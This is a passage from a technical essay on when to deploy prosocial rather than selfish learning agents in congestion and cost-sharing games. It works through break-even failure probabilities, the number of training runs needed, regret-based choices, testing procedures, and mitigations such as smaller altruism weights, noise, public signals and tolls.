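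The same sensitivity limits what a developer can conclude from an average, since a different network, learning rate or set of partners may produce a different result. Even *Paradoxes*, which favours studying learning over equilibria, proves that the average can be arbitrarily far above the optimum in congestion games with positive, increasing linear delays. It concludes that evaluating performance comes down to "case-by-case empiricism".

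That is acceptable for a developer who has one system and can test it, but it is much less useful to a company that releases an agent for customers to use in systems the company will never see.

### A worked decision

Suppose selfish agents reliably settle at 4/3 of the optimal cost, or about 1.33 times. Prosocial agents reach the optimum with probability 1 − *q* and get stuck at 2.8 times the optimum, the ratio from the six-resource game, with probability *q*. Their expected cost is

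$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot 2.8 = 1 + 1.8q.$$

This is lower than the selfish cost only if *q* is below (1/3)/1.8, or about 0.185.

The developer doesn't know *q*, but it can train the agents several times and count failures. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on *q* is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. If *q* were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs would be less than 5%.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on *q* | Expected cost at that limit |
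|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.81 |
| 14 | 19.3% | 1.35 |
| 15 | 18.1% | 1.33 |
| 20 | 14% | 1.25 |

After five clean runs, prosocial agents could therefore still lead to far worse outcomes than selfish ones. The developer needs at least 15 clean runs to bring the limit below the break-even point, or 24 in total if one fails.

A developer who cares only about expected cost could decide sooner, because this standard requires strong evidence before deploying prosocial agents but none before keeping selfish ones. If the developer initially considers every value of *q* equally likely, the expected value of *q* after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n*+2). After four clean runs it is 1/6 and the expected cost is 1.30, so prosocial agents already look slightly better.

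That starting assumption may be poor if the developer knows something about the game. In the six-resource game, players with α = 1 got stuck a quarter of the time when they took turns and at most 1.5% of the time when they adjusted gradually. The break-even point lies between these rates, so changing only the learning rule could reverse the choice.

The break-even point has the same form for other costs. If *G* is the cost when prosocial agents succeed, *B* the cost when they fail and *S* the cost with selfish agents, prosocial agents have the lower expected cost when

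$$q < \frac{S-G}{B-G}.$$

A developer who has seen no failures has no measurement of *B*, but a theorem can give an upper limit on it. In the next table, *S* is still 4/3, *G* is still 1, and *B* comes from the bounds in earlier sections.

| Source of *B* | *B* | Break-even *q* | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-resource game | 2.8 | 18.5% | 15 |
| Linear congestion games, everyone at α = 1 | 3 | 16.7% | 17 |
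| Linear congestion games, weights from 0 to 1 | 7 | 5.6% | 53 |
| Cost sharing, ten players at α = 0.5 | 20 | 1.8% | 170 |
| Cost sharing, everyone at α = 1 | unbounded | 0 | no number is enough |

The bound thus determines how many runs the developer needs. In a cost-sharing system with fully altruistic agents, no number of successful runs is enough unless the developer can limit the loss some other way, such as capping the price of the facilities.

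### If expected cost isn't the goal

Someone who wants the best possible worst case would choose selfish agents here for any *q* above zero, since 1.33 is lower than 2.8. Training runs can't change this choice, because no finite number of them can show that a failure is impossible. But an analysis of the game could change it by showing that the optimum is the only equilibrium and that learning converges to it.

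Another approach is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the cost of the developer's choice minus the cost of the better option in hindsight. If prosocial agents would have succeeded, the regret from choosing selfish ones is 0.33. If prosocial agents fail, the regret from choosing them is 2.8 − 1.33 = 1.47. This approach also favours selfish agents, but it would favour prosocial ones if the cost of failure were below 1.67.

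A developer with many separate sites can lower its largest possible regret by using prosocial agents at only some of them. Suppose the agents will either succeed at every site or fail at every site, and the developer uses them at a share *x* of the sites. Its average regret is 0.33(1−*x*) if they would succeed and 1.47*x* if they fail. The two are equal at *x* = 0.185, where the largest regret is 0.27, compared with 0.33 if the developer uses the agents nowhere. Minimising the largest regret therefore supports a trial at just under a fifth of the sites, even though it rules out full deployment.

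### What should change the weight of each

A developer that knows the game and can list its equilibria doesn't need to rely on a bound for a whole class of games. The six-resource game has only eight arrangements. With 22 drivers on two routes there are about four million, but if the drivers are interchangeable, only the number on each route matters, which leaves 23 cases. The developer can check every case to find the pure equilibria, then use training runs to estimate how often agents reach each one. Checking every case becomes impossible with hundreds of cars that have different destinations. In a related distinction, Garrido-Merchán separates planning in a known game from learning in an unknown one, and warns that a method that works for planning may be unusable for learning.

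Results from training deserve more weight when the developer controls every participant, because the tests can then include the same agents as the real system. When agents will interact with strangers, theorems about mixed groups matter more. With linear delays, for example, replacing half the selfish drivers with altruists can raise the average travel time by half. Theorems also provide some guarantees for mixed groups that no test could establish. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Blum and colleagues that the bound of 2 for valid utility games holds even if additional players behave arbitrarily.

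Bad outcomes matter less if the developer can notice and reverse them. In the worked decision, suppose an operator detects a failure after 10% of the operating period and switches to selfish agents. The average cost of a failure then falls from 2.8 to 1.48, and the break-even *q* rises from 18.5% to 69%. If detection takes half the period, the break-even *q* is 31%.

But a partial reversal can look like a mistake. In the ten-player cost-sharing game, an operator who first moved only one agent to the cheap facility would see the social cost rise and might undo the change, so the operator needs a plan for moving the whole group at once.

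If a failure is visible at the end of training, the developer can discard that run and train again before deployment. With a failure rate of 25%, this takes an average of 1.33 training runs per usable system, which may be acceptable. This works only if the agents stop learning after training and meet the same partners and conditions in deployment as in training.

Whether sites fail together doesn't affect the expected cost, but it does affect the risk that the average cost across sites exceeds the selfish level. If *q* is 10% and 100 sites train their agents independently, at least 19 sites must fail for this to happen, which has a probability of about 0.5%. If all 100 sites copy agents from a single untested run, there is a 10% chance that all of them fail. Average results are therefore a better guide for many independent systems, while a developer about to copy one policy everywhere should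 give more weight to the worst case.

Deliberate interference also makes the worst case more relevant. If an outsider can influence the agents, *q* may depend on what the outsider wants, and results from random starting points are weak evidence about it. At α = 1 in the six-resource game, an outsider could pay one player to accept a rise of 9.5 in the social cost and a second to accept a further 4.5. The third would then join them unpaid, and the outsider could stop paying because no player would want to switch back alone. Selfish players, by contrast, would return to the short routes as soon as the payments stopped.

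*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that, in general, such influence can require only small payments. Its payment rule steers no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium, and the average payment shrinks as the learners' regret does. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers a payer who doesn't know the agents' goals and has to learn them from how the agents respond to payments. Both papers aim at desirable outcomes, but an attacker could use similar methods, so keeping an agent's reward function secret may offer little protection.

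### Tests that use both kinds of evidence

A useful test compares prosocial and selfish agents in the same game, with the same learning algorithm and tuning effort. The selfish group provides the value of *S* for the break-even formula.

The developer should choose the number of runs in advance and report every run. If it stops as soon as it has a series without failures, or tunes the agents on the same seeds it uses for the final count, the upper limit on *q* will be too low. The report should include the mean, the number of failures, the outcome of the worst run and the outcome for the poorest agent, since the total can be high even when one agent gets nothing.

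Sampling random starting policies is an inefficient way to find a rare bad equilibrium. If 1.5% of starts lead to the one in the six-resource game, the developer needs 199 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A search for equilibria finds it immediately, and a single run from an adverse start then confirms that it attracts learners. If each player begins with a 96% chance of taking the long route, all three stay on it under gradual learning at α = 1. Selfish agents with the same start return to the short routes, which shows that the prosocial reward creates the bad equilibrium.

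In a system too large for such a search, the developer can produce adverse starts by training the agents to maximise the social cost, then restore their normal rewards and see whether they recover. If the agents recover, that is evidence against a trap near that start, although there may be traps elsewhere. If they don't, the developer has found a realistic value for *B*. These runs shouldn't count towards the estimate of *q*, because they don't represent how training normally begins.

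The tests should also vary the share of prosocial agents from none to all. The trap in the six-resource game appears only when all three players are altruistic, while the harm in the three-road example is greatest at an even split, so a test at either share alone would miss one of them. The selfish agents in these tests should keep learning, because much of the harm in the three-road example comes from selfish drivers taking the space that altruists leave. If outsiders will have access to the system, the developer can add an agent whose reward is the social cost of everyone else to see whether it can push the group into a bad equilibrium.

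### Keeping the gain and reducing the risk

The simplest precaution is a smaller altruism weight. In linear congestion games, raising α from 0 to 0.25 lowers the upper bound on the price of stability from 2 to 1.6, which is 40% of the improvement at α = 1. But it also raises the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.67, a third of the increase at α = 1. Chen and colleagues also prove that when all players have the same weight, the bound from a smoothness argument at an intermediate weight never exceeds the larger of the bounds at the two ends of the range.

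Within a particular game, the weight must be high enough to stop agents from leaving the optimum and low enough that they still leave bad arrangements. Sometimes no weight meets both conditions. If the same agents play the first Prisoner's Dilemma and the six-resource game, α must be at least 2/3 to make cooperation stable in the first and below 0.5 to avoid the trap in the second. The developer would have to use a different weight in each game.

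Choosing the starting policies can give a stronger guarantee. When every agent has α = 1, the social cost never rises if they make improving changes one at a time or adjust gradually, so a developer can train the agents selfishly first and then switch on the prosocial reward. In the worked decision, the agents would start at 1.33 times the optimum and could not end up at 2.8 times the optimum.

This guarantee fails if the agents change their strategies in large simultaneous steps, misjudge the effects of their actions or share the system with selfish agents. It also limits only the loss and does not ensure a gain. In the Stag Hunt, two agents that have learned to forage selfishly will keep foraging at α = 1. To get the gain as well, the developer could train a second group from a more cooperative start and keep whichever group does better.

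Randomness in the agents' choices can also help them leave a bad equilibrium. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) studies players who usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the option gets worse. When players revise their choices one at a time and the noise is very small, they spend almost all their time in the states with the lowest potential. In a congestion game with α = 1, the potential equals the social cost, so these states are socially optimal.

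In the six-resource game, a player must accept a rise of only 0.5 in the social cost to leave the trap, but a rise of 9.5 to leave the optimum. At a noise level where a player accepts the smaller rise about 12% of the time, it practically never accepts the larger one. But the guarantee is weaker if several players may revise at once. In that case, the same paper proves only that the outcomes where players spend their time in the long run include at least one Nash equilibrium.

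Noise can favour the wrong equilibrium if the altruism weight α is too low. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner that chooses at random. If hunting alone has a payoff of −4, the risk-dominant action is to forage when agents are selfish and to hunt once α exceeds 2/3.

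Public signals can remove bad equilibria. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci (2024) study players who each have a publicly announced preferred strategy, or signal, that they don't have to follow. Each player considers its own actual cost plus α times the delay it would cause the others if they all followed their signals.

The difference matters in the six-resource game. When all three players are on the long routes and α = 1, Cat normally stays on hers because returning to her short route would slow Ben down. The result changes when the signals recommend the short routes. If Ann and Ben followed their signals, Cat's long route would add 4 to their delays and her short route would add nothing. She therefore has both a selfish and an altruistic reason to return, and the trap disappears.

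For linear congestion games in which the signals describe an optimal arrangement, Bilò and Vinci prove that the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is exactly

$$\frac{5-2\alpha}{2+\alpha}\qquad\text{for } 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

With signals, the bound falls from 2.5 at α = 0 to 1.6 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1. Without signals, it rises from 2.5 to 2.8 and 3 at the same values of α. From α = 2 upwards, the bound with signals equals α, so altruism above α = 2.5 makes the bound worse than it is for selfish players.

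The proof doesn't extend to other classes of games. Suppose ten players share a facility that costs 9 when the signals recommend one that costs 1. At α = 1, a player that stays pays 0.9 and counts a cost of 1 for the nine others, who would share the recommended facility without it. A player that leaves pays 1 and counts 0.9 for the others. Both totals are 1.9, so all ten may stay, at nine times the optimal cost. With signals, the players would leave any facility that costs more than 9, which prevents the much worse outcomes that are possible without signals at α = 1.

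Selfish drivers would ignore the delay they cause others, but an authority could charge them for it. Bilò and Vinci show that a personal toll equal to the delay a driver would cause others who follow their signals has the same effect as α = 1. Every pure equilibrium is then optimal if the social cost excludes toll payments, and has at most twice the optimal social cost if it includes them.

Finding an optimal arrangement to announce is computationally hard, but an approximate one may be enough. If the signalled arrangement has 1.2 times the optimal cost, the bound at α = 1 rises from 1 to 1.2. If the system in the worked decision were a linear congestion game, signalling an arrangement whose cost is at most a third above the optimum would make every pure equilibrium at least as good as the selfish outcome. The developer would then no longer need to estimate *q* for agents that reach a pure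 equilibrium.
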